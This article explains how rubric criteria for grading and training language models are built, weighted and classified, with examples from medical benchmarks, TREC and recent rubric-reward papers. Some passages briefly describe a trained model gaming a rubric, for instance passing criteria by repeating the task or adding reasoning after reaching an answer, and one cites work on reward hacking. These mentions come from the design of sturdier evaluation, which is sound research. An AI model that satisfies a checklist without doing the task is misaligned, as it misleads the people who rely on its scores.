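# Criterion types in rubrics for grading and training language models

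## What is a rubric criterion, and how does a list of criteria become a score?

In work on language models, a rubric is a list of written criteria for judging a response. The idea comes from schools, where a marking guide might give separate points for an essay's argument and its use of sources. A rubric for a language model works in much the same way, except that the grader is usually another language model and the criteria are often written for a single prompt. Developers use rubrics to evaluate finished models and, increasingly since 2025, to train new ones.

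Each criterion in the list is one requirement that a marker can check without looking at the others. "Tells the reader to call an ambulance" is a criterion, but "Is a good answer" is hardly one, since two markers could read it quite differently. Most rubrics give each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The judge is the model that reads the prompt and the response and decides whether the response meets the criteria. When the verdicts are used for training, researchers call the model being trained the policy.

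*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists four properties of a rubric. Its criteria are explicit, the relations between them are stated, they can be separated into independent units, and a second judge could repeat each check. The survey also sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into minimal yes/no propositions.

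### Why not an answer key, a rating or a preference?

Mathematics and programming tasks often don't need a rubric, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against tests, and return a 1 or a 0. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Medical advice can't be checked this way. Two good replies to a worried parent may have almost no sentences in common, and a single reply can be accurate, incomplete and badly worded at once. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed rubrics as the training signal for such tasks. In its formalism, checking against an answer key is a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, with a weight of 1, that a program can check.

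The simplest substitute for an answer key is to ask a judge for a mark from 1 to 10. This takes one call to the judge and no preparation, but the marks are often flawed. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric grading, cites evidence that judges asked for a direct score can give many responses the same value, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and return tied whole numbers even when the instructions ask for decimals. A judge that scores several qualities at once also tends to let one affect the mark for another, so fluent prose may raise the mark for accuracy. Checking each criterion in a separate call reduces this effect and records which requirements the response failed, which a single mark of 6 out of 10 doesn't show. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a rubric organises the judgement but doesn't remove the judge's inconsistencies and biases.

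Until recently, the usual choice for training was a preference-based reward model. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model learns from many thousands of these comparisons to give every response a number. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two numbers. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the recorded choices. But people's choices correlate with many things besides quality. Gunjal and colleagues list response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the features that such models overfit, and they count the volume of comparisons required as a further drawback. A reward model's parameters also don't show anyone why a response got its score, whereas a physician can read a rubric and object to a specific criterion.

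*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to do research with search tools, also argues that concrete items leave less room for the judge's biases, which keeps scores comparable between runs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but replaced conventional reward models with training data that includes rubrics for the rest. On those other tasks, the model being trained also acts as the judge, and training improves both its judging and its answers.

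### The weighted sum

Suppose a rubric has k criteria. For criterion j the judge returns a verdict cⱼ, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the criterion carries a weight wⱼ. The score is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

or, in words, the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. With positive weights, a response that meets everything scores 1 and a response that meets nothing scores 0. The division keeps scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty. This is additive aggregation: credit on one criterion can make up for a miss on another.

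An example comes from RaR-Medicine, a set of about 20,000 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues released. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, which measures how much base the blood lacks, is 40 mEq/L. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends starting with only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast is also risky.

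The rubric has seven items. Each has an importance label (Essential, Important, Optional or, for a common mistake, Pitfall), and in the training runs that used a weighted sum, the label alone determined the weight. The last column shows the scores for a response that calculates the 780 mEq, explains why a doctor would start with less, and warns against overcorrection, but doesn't say how much less to start with.

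| Criterion | What the response has to do | Label | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate calculation | Identify and apply the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe dosing recommendation | Clearly recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 |
| Partial correction justification | Explain that treatment begins with a partial correction, to avoid the complications of going too fast | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
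| Step-by-step calculation | Show how 40 × 65 × 0.3 comes to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Patient data accuracy | Bring the patient's weight and his pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values correctly into the explanation | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Base deficit interpretation | Mention that this base deficit means severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 0.3 |
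| Avoid overcorrection risk | Avoid giving the full calculated amount with no mention of the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The score is 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. If the response had given the dose and left out only the optional remark, it would have scored 5.0 / 5.3, or 0.94. Omitting the dose therefore lowers the score more than omitting the remark, but a response without the one figure the question asked for still gets about four-fifths of the credit.

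In the published rubric, the item in the Pitfall row describes a fault, failing to mention the risks, and has a weight of −1. The table uses a positive weight because, according to a footnote on the experiments, pitfalls count in positive form, so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the fault. A judge who took the published wording literally and applied the positive weight would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

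GPT-4o had also proposed numerical weights: 5 for each Essential item, 4, 3 and 3 for the Important ones, and 2 for the Optional one. Gunjal and colleagues used the fixed values instead, partly because they were easier to implement. The formula changes slightly when some weights are negative. Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the sum of the positive weights only, subtract from the numerator for each fault, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The same response would score 17 / 22, or 0.77, under this rule with GPT-4o's weights, and 0.73 if it had also committed the fault. The verdicts behind the 0.77 are the same as those behind the earlier 0.81 and only the weights differ, so a rubric score means little without its weights.

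### Leaving the sum to the judge

A developer can also give the judge the prompt, the response and the entire rubric, and ask for one overall score instead of calculating it from the individual criteria. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. They instruct the judge to consider all the criteria together and return a whole number from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The rubric still includes importance labels, but the developer doesn't have to decide whether an Important item is worth 0.7 or 0.6 of an Essential one.

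Whole-rubric scoring is also more efficient. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) adopts it to avoid a separate call for each criterion. How much this saves depends on the set-up, because the separate calls are short and can run in parallel. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the system writes and stores the rubric once per prompt, then runs only a batch of yes/no questions on each response. Whole-rubric scoring doesn't give a verdict on each criterion, so if the judge returns a 7 for the bicarbonate answer, a developer cannot tell whether it noticed the missing dose. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from whole-rubric scoring, and described fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control but sometimes brittle. They concluded that the choice depends on the application.

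### From score to training

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to update the policy so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and the judge scores every one. The algorithm computes an advantage for each response, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε), where rᵢ is the response's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers to the bicarbonate question score 1.00, 0.94, 0.81 and 0.62, the average is 0.84, so the answer without a dose, which scores 0.81, has a slightly negative advantage and becomes less likely.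 The same answer would have a positive advantage in a group that averaged below 0.81.

### From school marking to rubric rewards

Rubrics developed from marking guides into training signals over several years. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, had a model criticise and compare responses using written principles. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat it as the starting point of this development and contrast its fixed principles, which are the same for every input, with later rubrics written for a single prompt. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) came closer to a checklist. It split a safety policy into yes/no propositions about a response, then used rules to combine them into a ranking, from which it derived a reward. A simplified rule for requests that the model must refuse gives a rank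 of 7 to a short apology with a statement of inability, subtracts a point for each undesirable feature, such as judgemental language, and gives a rank of 1 to a refusal that contains disallowed content.

HealthBench is a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 distinct criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following) and is worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one criterion that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections,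 and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. In the 3,611 questions they selected, about 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid.

The grader (GPT-4.1 in the study by Agnoli and colleagues) decides which criteria a response meets. A program then adds up the points for those criteria, divides by the sum of the positive points available, and clips the result to between 0 and 1 to give the final score. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows the verdicts on a response about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. The response recommends fluids (+7) but gives no specific dose of clotting factor (0 of 8). It does not tell the user to call for help in its opening sentences (0 of 10), so it also meets the criterion for failing to direct the user to emergency help (−10). The total is −3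 out of a possible 25, so the final score is clipped to 0.

Scores on each axis give more detail than the total. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, which earned 38.2% of the available points overall. They scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, so they fell short mainly by leaving things out.

HealthBench used its rubrics to evaluate models. In a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as training rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training with scores from a judge that was given the whole rubric beat training with scores from a judge that was given no rubric, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In both cases the judge produced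 a single number from 1 to 10, so the gain came from including the criteria in its prompt, not from a weighted sum.

A reference answer helps the judge too. In another comparison, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 23.9% when trained with the bare rating, 31.7% with a rating against a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric derived from reference answers. Rating against a reference answer therefore gave about two-thirds of the rubric's gain over the bare rating. The effect of the judge's size was less predictable. Rubrics raised the policy's score on a medical test from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family. HealthBench also favors a model trained on medical rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, is better evidence that the policy had learned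 more than how to satisfy a checklist.

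## What kinds of criteria are there?

The four labels on the bicarbonate rubric describe two properties of a criterion. Essential, Important and Optional rank how much it matters, while Pitfall marks a fault to avoid. These properties are independent, since a fault can be trivial or dangerous. Criteria also differ in at least seven other ways. The table shows all nine for an invented request to plan a one-day walking tour for the user's elderly parents in under 300 words. The request adapts an example in *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark with human-written rubrics, where a tour for the elderly implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

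| Axis | One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Must-have: the parents can manage the route | Nice-to-have: suggests a café with a view |
| Sign | Merit: includes rest breaks (adds points) | Fault: sends them up a long staircase (deducts points) |
| Presence or absence | Presence-based: names a starting point | Absence-based: contains no wrong opening hours |
| Stated in the request? | Explicit: stays under 300 words | Implicit: includes rest breaks |
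| Room for opinion | Objective: stays under 300 words | Subjective: has a warm tone |
| Number of requirements | Atomic: gives the walking time between stops | Compound: gives walking times and opening hours |
| Verdict | Yes/no: includes a lunch stop | Graded: has a comfortable pace, from 1 to 5 |
| Range of use | Prompt-specific: includes rest breaks | Generic: answers every part of the question |
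| Object of the check | Final output: the itinerary lists opening hours | Process: the model looked up the hours before writing |

### Must-have and nice-to-have

The split by importance is older than rubrics for language models. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), Voorhees, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported a pilot test of systems that answered questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?". A human assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either contained or did not, and marked as vital those that a good definition must include. For Reeve, the vital nuggets were his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment. His autobiography and activism were listed but not marked vital.

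Recall was the share of vital nuggets that a response contained. Each nugget found, vital or not, also added 100 characters to the response's length allowance, and exceeding the total allowance lowered the precision score. The allowance for a non-vital nugget therefore offset the space it took, but including it did not raise recall. Voorhees called this a "don't care" condition. One sample response contained two of the three vital nuggets and one non-vital nugget, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters.

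This method became part of TREC, an annual series of evaluations for search and question-answering systems. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees) applied it to 64 open-ended questions about people, organisations and things. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) calls the non-vital nuggets "okay". In its example, about the American seniors' organisation AARP, the fact that membership starts at 50 is a vital nugget, and the fact that volunteers do most of the work is an okay one.

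They also found the split unstable. The only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a system that left out this date scored zero whatever else it reported. The median score was zero on 41 of the 64 questions in 2004. Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label every nugget, then weighted each nugget by the number of people who called it vital. They compared the resulting system rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For 2004, rankings based on individual assessors' labels had an average τ of 0.920 with the official ranking and 0.941 with the ranking based on the combined weights. The comparison slightly favours the combined weights, because they include each assessor's own vote. Adding a second assessor brought a significant improvement, but adding more did not.

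The medical benchmark *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) brought the terms must-have and nice-to-have to the grading of language models. Physicians answered 201 questions that patients had asked on an online health service. Six other physicians, with suggestions from GPT-4, broke the answers into 1,589 statements and agreed as a group which were crucial to tell the patient (892 Must Have) and which were supplementary (697 Nice to Have). For a question about itchy ringworm, three of the four statements were Must Have, and the fourth, a fact about ringworm unrelated to the itch, was Nice to Have.

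Like TREC, K-QA counts only the must-have statements towards completeness. It also counts how many statements of either kind a response contradicts, so a response is penalized for contradicting a nice-to-have fact but not for leaving it out.

Language models now do some of this work. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) brings back the vital and okay labels and uses language models to automate the old method. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o sorted medical statements into must-have and nice-to-have.

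Gunjal and colleagues added a middle level and a label for faults. Their instructions to the model that wrote the medical rubrics define an Essential item as a critical fact or safety check without which the response is invalid. An Important item strongly affects quality, and an Optional item adds helpful style or depth. The weighted sum is less strict than the definition of Essential, since the bicarbonate answer lacked an Essential item and still scored 0.81.

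RaR-Medicine contains about 155,000 criteria: 34.1% Important, 30.7% Essential, 22.1% Optional and 13.1% Pitfall. The instructions specified 7 to 20 criteria per question, but the average is only 7.5, including about one Pitfall. The companion set, RaR-Science, has nearly the same mix (34.8%, 28.4%, 22.3% and 14.5%), although it covers physics, chemistry and biology and a different model, o3-mini, wrote its criteria. The proportions therefore probably depend more on the instructions, which are very similar for both sets, than on what a good answer in either field needs.

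*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses three tiers with five criteria each. Its 223 professional tasks are ones in which the obvious reading of the problem is wrong. Mandatory criteria test whether the response recognises the real problem, and a response that fails any of them scores zero for the task. In one task, a job candidate claims to have a rival offer of $210,000, but the data suggest that she is bluffing, and a mandatory criterion requires the response to advise against an immediate counter-offer at the top of the budget. Good-to-have criteria test depth, and ideal criteria test for details that only an experienced practitioner would add.

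KWBench has no separate label for faults, but 28% of its 1,131 mandatory criteria test whether the response avoids a particular wrong answer. Although these criteria describe mistakes, a response earns credit by avoiding them, and they are as binding as criteria that require a fact.

Maloo also gives rules for writing criteria, meant to stop a response from passing by repeating the task. A criterion should require an explanation instead of an observation. For a message about layoffs, "identifies the remaining staff as the audience" is too easy. A better criterion also requires the response to say why, which is that these staff determine the company's future and may leave. Similarly, a criterion should require a proposed remedy instead of a predicted risk. Facts that the response could copy from the supplied files share one mandatory slot, and at least 40% of the criteria should concern solutions.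 If any response that meets one criterion also meets another, the writer merges them or cuts one. Finally, the writer imagines responses of different quality. A competent one should pass all five mandatory criteria and three or four good-to-have ones, while a superficial one should fail one or two mandatory criteria. Maloo did not collect human answers to confirm this calibration.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, sort criteria into three types by their effect on the reward. Required criteria form the basic score, bonus criteria can only add to it, and penalty criteria can only subtract from it. In their training run on instruction following, they made every criterion required, so the run did not test the other two types.

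Other authors express importance as a number. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight between −10 and 10, with 1 to 3 for nice-to-have details. ResearcherBench, a set of AI research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their framework, weights criteria from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead labels severity as nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication.

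| Scheme | Must-have | In between | Nice-to-have | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC nuggets, Voorhees | Vital | – | Non-vital, later "okay" | – |
| K-QA, Manes and colleagues | Must Have | – | Nice to Have | – |
| Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | Essential | Important | Optional | Pitfall |
| KWBench, Maloo | Mandatory | Good-to-have | Ideal | No separate label |
| ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues | Required | – | Bonus | Penalty |
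| *PRBench* | High positive weights | Middle positive weights | +1 to +3 | Negative weights |
| *MetaRubric* | Must-have | Should-have | Nice-to-have | Contraindication |

The labels in the same column are only roughly equivalent. A response that misses a mandatory criterion in KWBench scores zero, while one that misses an Essential criterion in Rubrics as Rewards loses only part of its score. An okay nugget at TREC earned no credit by itself, but an Optional criterion in Rubrics as Rewards has a weight of 0.3.

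### Faults and absences

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) defines a negative criterion as one that has a negative weight and describes a behaviour to avoid. "Negative" refers to how the criterion affects the score, whereas "presence-based" and "absence-based" refer to what the judge has to look for. A negative criterion can therefore penalise an omission, as in HealthBench's criterion for failing to direct the user to emergency help, where a response avoids the penalty by including that direction.

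*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines presence-based criteria as those that reward a response for containing something. It divides absence-based criteria into constraints, which forbid some content, and verified correctness, which requires the judge to check independently that the response is true. Shan and Shao quote the criterion "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy", which is presence-based. A judge can find that statement without checking anything else in the response.

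*Eat Your Precision* (2026) has more detailed rules, which classify a criterion by its wording before anyone looks at a response. A criterion is absence-based if its wording forbids or limits something, as in "contains no errors" or "only X". A criterion that both requires and forbids content is also absence-based, even if the prohibition is a single clause in a long list of required content. The word "correctly" does not make a criterion absence-based when it applies to a specific fact, so "correctly states that X" is presence-based.

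The two definitions can classify the same negative criterion differently. HealthBench's negative criterion about a double dose of warfarin contains no prohibition, so the rules in *Eat Your Precision*, read literally, would make it presence-based. Under the other definition it is absence-based, because it penalises undesirable content. MetaRubric avoids some of this confusion by recording separately whether each criterion describes desired content or undesirable behaviour.

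### Hard rules and principles

Several systems sort criteria into "hard rules" and "principles", but they define the two differently. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a large collection of prompts with model-written rubrics, hard rules are explicit, objective constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit. Principles are implicit qualities of strong responses that also apply to other prompts. The model writing the rubric can usually copy hard rules from the prompt, but principles are harder to find. To help the model identify them, OpenRubrics shows it a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt.

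Papers use the terms "hard rule" and "principle" differently. In OpenRubrics, hard rules are explicit criteria and principles are implicit ones. In *CDRRM* (2026), hard rules are necessary, while principles are optional and subjective, and the judge uses principles only if it needs them to choose between two responses. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), hard rules are pass/fail requirements whose violation makes a response unacceptable, and principles are qualities that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree.

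Mehta and colleagues label each criterion in their set separately as explicit or implicit and as objective or subjective. This allows for combinations that a single pair of terms leaves out. If a user asks for a funny speech, the requirement is explicit but subjective. Step-free access on the walking tour is implicit but objective, since anyone with a map could check it.

Implicit criteria depend on a correct reading of the request. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in that language. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and training on it would teach a model to ignore context. Their experts therefore write down what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

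### One requirement or several, yes/no or graded

Most guides recommend atomic criteria, which each check one thing. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, warns against a single criterion that requires a response to name Ares as the god of war and Zeus and Hera as his parents. A yes/no verdict can't give partial credit to a response with the right god and the wrong parents, so GIM splits the criterion in two. It also forbids overlapping criteria, such as "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob", which would both give credit for identifying Bob as the victim.

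Some requirements lose their meaning when an author splits them. One K-QA statement recommends treating high blood pressure in diabetic patients with either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both. Separate criteria for the two drug classes would give the highest score to a response that prescribed both, which the physician had ruled out. Manes and colleagues kept the choice between the classes in one must-have statement and moved the optional additions for each class into nice-to-have statements. Mehta and colleagues recommend "maximum viable atomicity", the smallest unit that still has meaning, because finer splitting can give partial credit to confidently wrong answers.

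Authors who agree that each criterion should test only one thing still disagree about what counts as one thing. Maloo allows one exception to the rule, which is that a criterion may name a point and also require the reason for it. But one of the model criteria for the layoff message requires three separate facts from the files: a six-point fall in staff engagement, job security as the top concern in a survey, and a second round of layoffs within 18 months.

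Criteria also differ in whether their verdicts are yes/no or graded. Rao and Callison-Burch allow yes/no criteria, ordinal criteria with ordered levels, and nominal criteria with unordered categories. In a set of 100 chatbot conversations they built, factual accuracy is yes/no, helpfulness and naturalness are ordinal, and response length is nominal. Each option has its own value between 0 and 1, so its place in the list doesn't determine its score. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) grades nugget matches as full, partial or none. A partial match has the core idea but lacks a critical qualifier, object, mechanism or condition, and a response that contradicts the nugget gets none.

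A graded verdict can give a response half credit without splitting the criterion in two, but it doesn't show which half the response missed.

### Generic criteria and criteria on the process

Gunjal and colleagues wrote four generic criteria for all prompts to compare with their prompt-specific rubrics. A response should be free of factual errors, answer all essential parts of the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. A judge can apply these criteria to any response, but has to work out the correct facts and essential parts itself. GIM's guidelines instead put the answer in the criterion. For example, "Calculates the length of side AB" is a bad criterion because it leaves out the answer, while "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is a good one.

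GIM gives similar advice on style, replacing "clearly formatted to be easy to read" with "Uses a bullet-point list". The new criterion is easier to check, but a response in short, clear paragraphs would fail it. Making a subjective criterion objective in this way may also change what it measures.

Most criteria concern the final response. Chen and colleagues call these output-level and contrast them with process-level criteria, which assess each step of a model's reasoning or each action of an agent, such as a call to an outside tool. Process-level criteria are meant to catch right answers reached by faulty reasoning. In *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and research writing produced criteria on tool calls, with examples of the tools they expected the agent to use.

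The boundary is less clear when a response shows its working. The judge grades the step-by-step item in the bicarbonate rubric by looking for the calculation in the final text, but a model could have added that calculation after arriving at the figure some other way.

### What a criterion is based on

Chen and colleagues also classify rubrics by what their criteria are based on. Task-grounded rubrics are based on the request. They cover the user's stated constraints, general dimensions of quality, and the user's unstated expectations. Behaviour-grounded rubrics are based on what models have produced. An author may study reasoning traces, collect past errors or compare competing responses. Knowledge-grounded rubrics are based on outside authority, such as a fact-checking database, a statute or financial guidelines.

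This classification separates rubrics that otherwise look similar. According to the survey, CDRRM, PRBench and the earlier system G-Eval all score several dimensions of a final response, but CDRRM takes its criteria from model outputs, PRBench from professional knowledge and G-Eval from task instructions. The classes are less distinct when applied to single criteria. KWBench's mandatory criteria draw on both practitioners' knowledge of how a salary negotiation works and predictions of the mistakes that models will make. The survey also puts rubrics for diagnosing reasoning in the behaviour-grounded class, although it already separates process from output on another axis.

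### One criterion on every axis

For example, the second item in the bicarbonate rubric requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours. GPT-4o labelled it Essential, which makes it a must-have, and gave it a positive weight, which makes it a merit. Under the design of the training runs that used a weighted sum, it is also prompt-specific, and the judge answers yes or no based only on the final response.

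The remaining four take some interpretation. The criterion is presence-based because a response meets it by containing the recommendation. It is explicit because the user asked for a dose over four hours, although the figure of 150 comes from the reference answer. It is mostly objective, but a judge still has to decide whether 200 mEq is "about" 150. It names both an amount and a period, but it is atomic in the sense that Mehta and colleagues recommend. Splitting it would give half the credit to a response that advised giving 150 mEq within ten minutes, which is dangerous.

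Authors nearly always record a criterion's importance and sign, because the score depends on them. They less often label criteria as explicit or objective, and atomicity is normally a rule for writing criteria, not a label on them. Authors usually leave the classification of criteria as presence-based or absence-based to later analysis. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a language model to sort 12,956 existing criteria from 500 prompts, and the presence-based ones held about nine-tenths of the weight. Such shares depend partly on the sorting rules. Under the rules in *Eat Your Precision*, adding "without unnecessary detail" to a criterion that lists five required facts would move all of its weight to the absence-based class.

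## Do criteria have to come from experts?

HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write rubrics for 5,000 conversations, and a training set can contain many times as many prompts. Expert grounding means basing criteria on specialists' judgement, either directly or through reference answers and professional sources. The four main ways to produce criteria differ mostly in how much specialist time they take.

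Specialists can write the criteria themselves. For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. The work is slow. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), scientists, financiers and consultants spent about 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, which included inventing the task, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three responses, all without help from a language model. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, took more than 2,800 hours of human labour and has just over 2,500 criteria, or roughly one criterion per hour.

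A model can also derive criteria from a reference answer that a specialist has written or approved, so the specialist supplies one answer instead of a list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric-writing model a question and its reference answer, and told it that the answer was ideal but not necessarily exhaustive. But the criteria also inherit any peculiarities of the reference. Wang and colleagues cite DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for research reports, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the reference answers and the criteria. The same model then scored over 97% on every axis, by far the best result.

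Source documents can replace the reference answer. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a question, an answer and a rubric from each web document in a single step. After automatic checks, 101,847 questions remained, with 1.1 million criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts without a document. An agent searches for relevant facts and common errors in up to ten steps, and a model then turns the findings into criteria.

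The cheapest way to get criteria is to give a model the prompt and ask what a good answer needs. *Many Voices, One Reward* also gives the model a sample answer, which the model wrote itself, and asks for criteria five times, from the viewpoints of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B both writing the criteria and judging the answers, accuracy on RewardBench-2, a test of judges, rose from 64.4% with a single generic viewpoint to 74.5% with all five. The "domain expert" is the same model with different instructions, so no human expert is involved.

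### Training on physicians' rubrics and on model-written ones

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians, rubrics based on reference answers, and rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 held-out ones. In each training run with a rubric, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating.

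| Training signal | Score on the 1,000 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, no judge | 20.4% |

The model-written rubrics that drew on reference answers did 1.1 points better than the physicians' own. This is surprising, because HealthBench also grades the test responses on physicians' criteria, which should favour a policy trained on rubrics from the same group of physicians. But the lead is too small to rely on. What appears to be the same set-up scores 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another in the paper, so two runs may differ by more than 1.1 points. It is safer to conclude that the two sources did about equally well.

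The model-written rubrics scored 3.9 points lower without reference answers. A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and using both worked better than using either one.

The expert answers were much less useful as text to imitate, since fine-tuning the policy on them gave the lowest score of all. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating rubrics, found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics, which may be part of the reason. An answer can also contain the facts a rubric needs without being well written or complete.

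Gunjal and colleagues then varied the model that wrote the rubrics, with no reference answers and a slightly larger training set. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result with physicians' rubrics. The other scores were 32.7% for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-72B, 32.4% for o3-mini, 31.9% for Qwen-7B and 31.1% for Qwen-32B. They conclude that more capable models generally write more effective rubrics, but the trend is weak, and Qwen-7B's rubrics led to a higher score than Qwen-32B's. Even the lowest of these scores was about 7 points above the score with the bare rating.

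### Can one generic list serve every prompt?

A generic list would remove the need to write a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) as a training reward, and the policy did worse than one trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic criteria missing both what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes a model is likely to make on it.

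The results in *ARES* are more favourable to generic criteria. Li and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with four rewards and tested each resulting model on seven benchmarks. The table shows the scores on three of the benchmarks and the average of all seven. WritingBench tests writing quality, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or keyword.

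| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| Generic rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Comparison with reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

Question-specific rubrics beat the generic list by 0.9 points on average, but that lead came entirely from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the generic list was ahead by about half a point. On HealthBench, question-specific rubrics came last, behind even a judge with no rubric, the reverse of what Gunjal and colleagues found.

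The two studies used different policies, judges and questions, so it is hard to say why they disagree. One possible reason is that a rubric built from a single web document mostly rewards facts from that document, while HealthBench also gives points for things like asking about missing context. The IFEval result is easier to explain, because one prompt may set a word limit and the next may require a particular format, and no generic criterion can state both. Prompt-specific criteria therefore seem most valuable where requirements vary most from prompt to prompt.

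### A wide gap in judging

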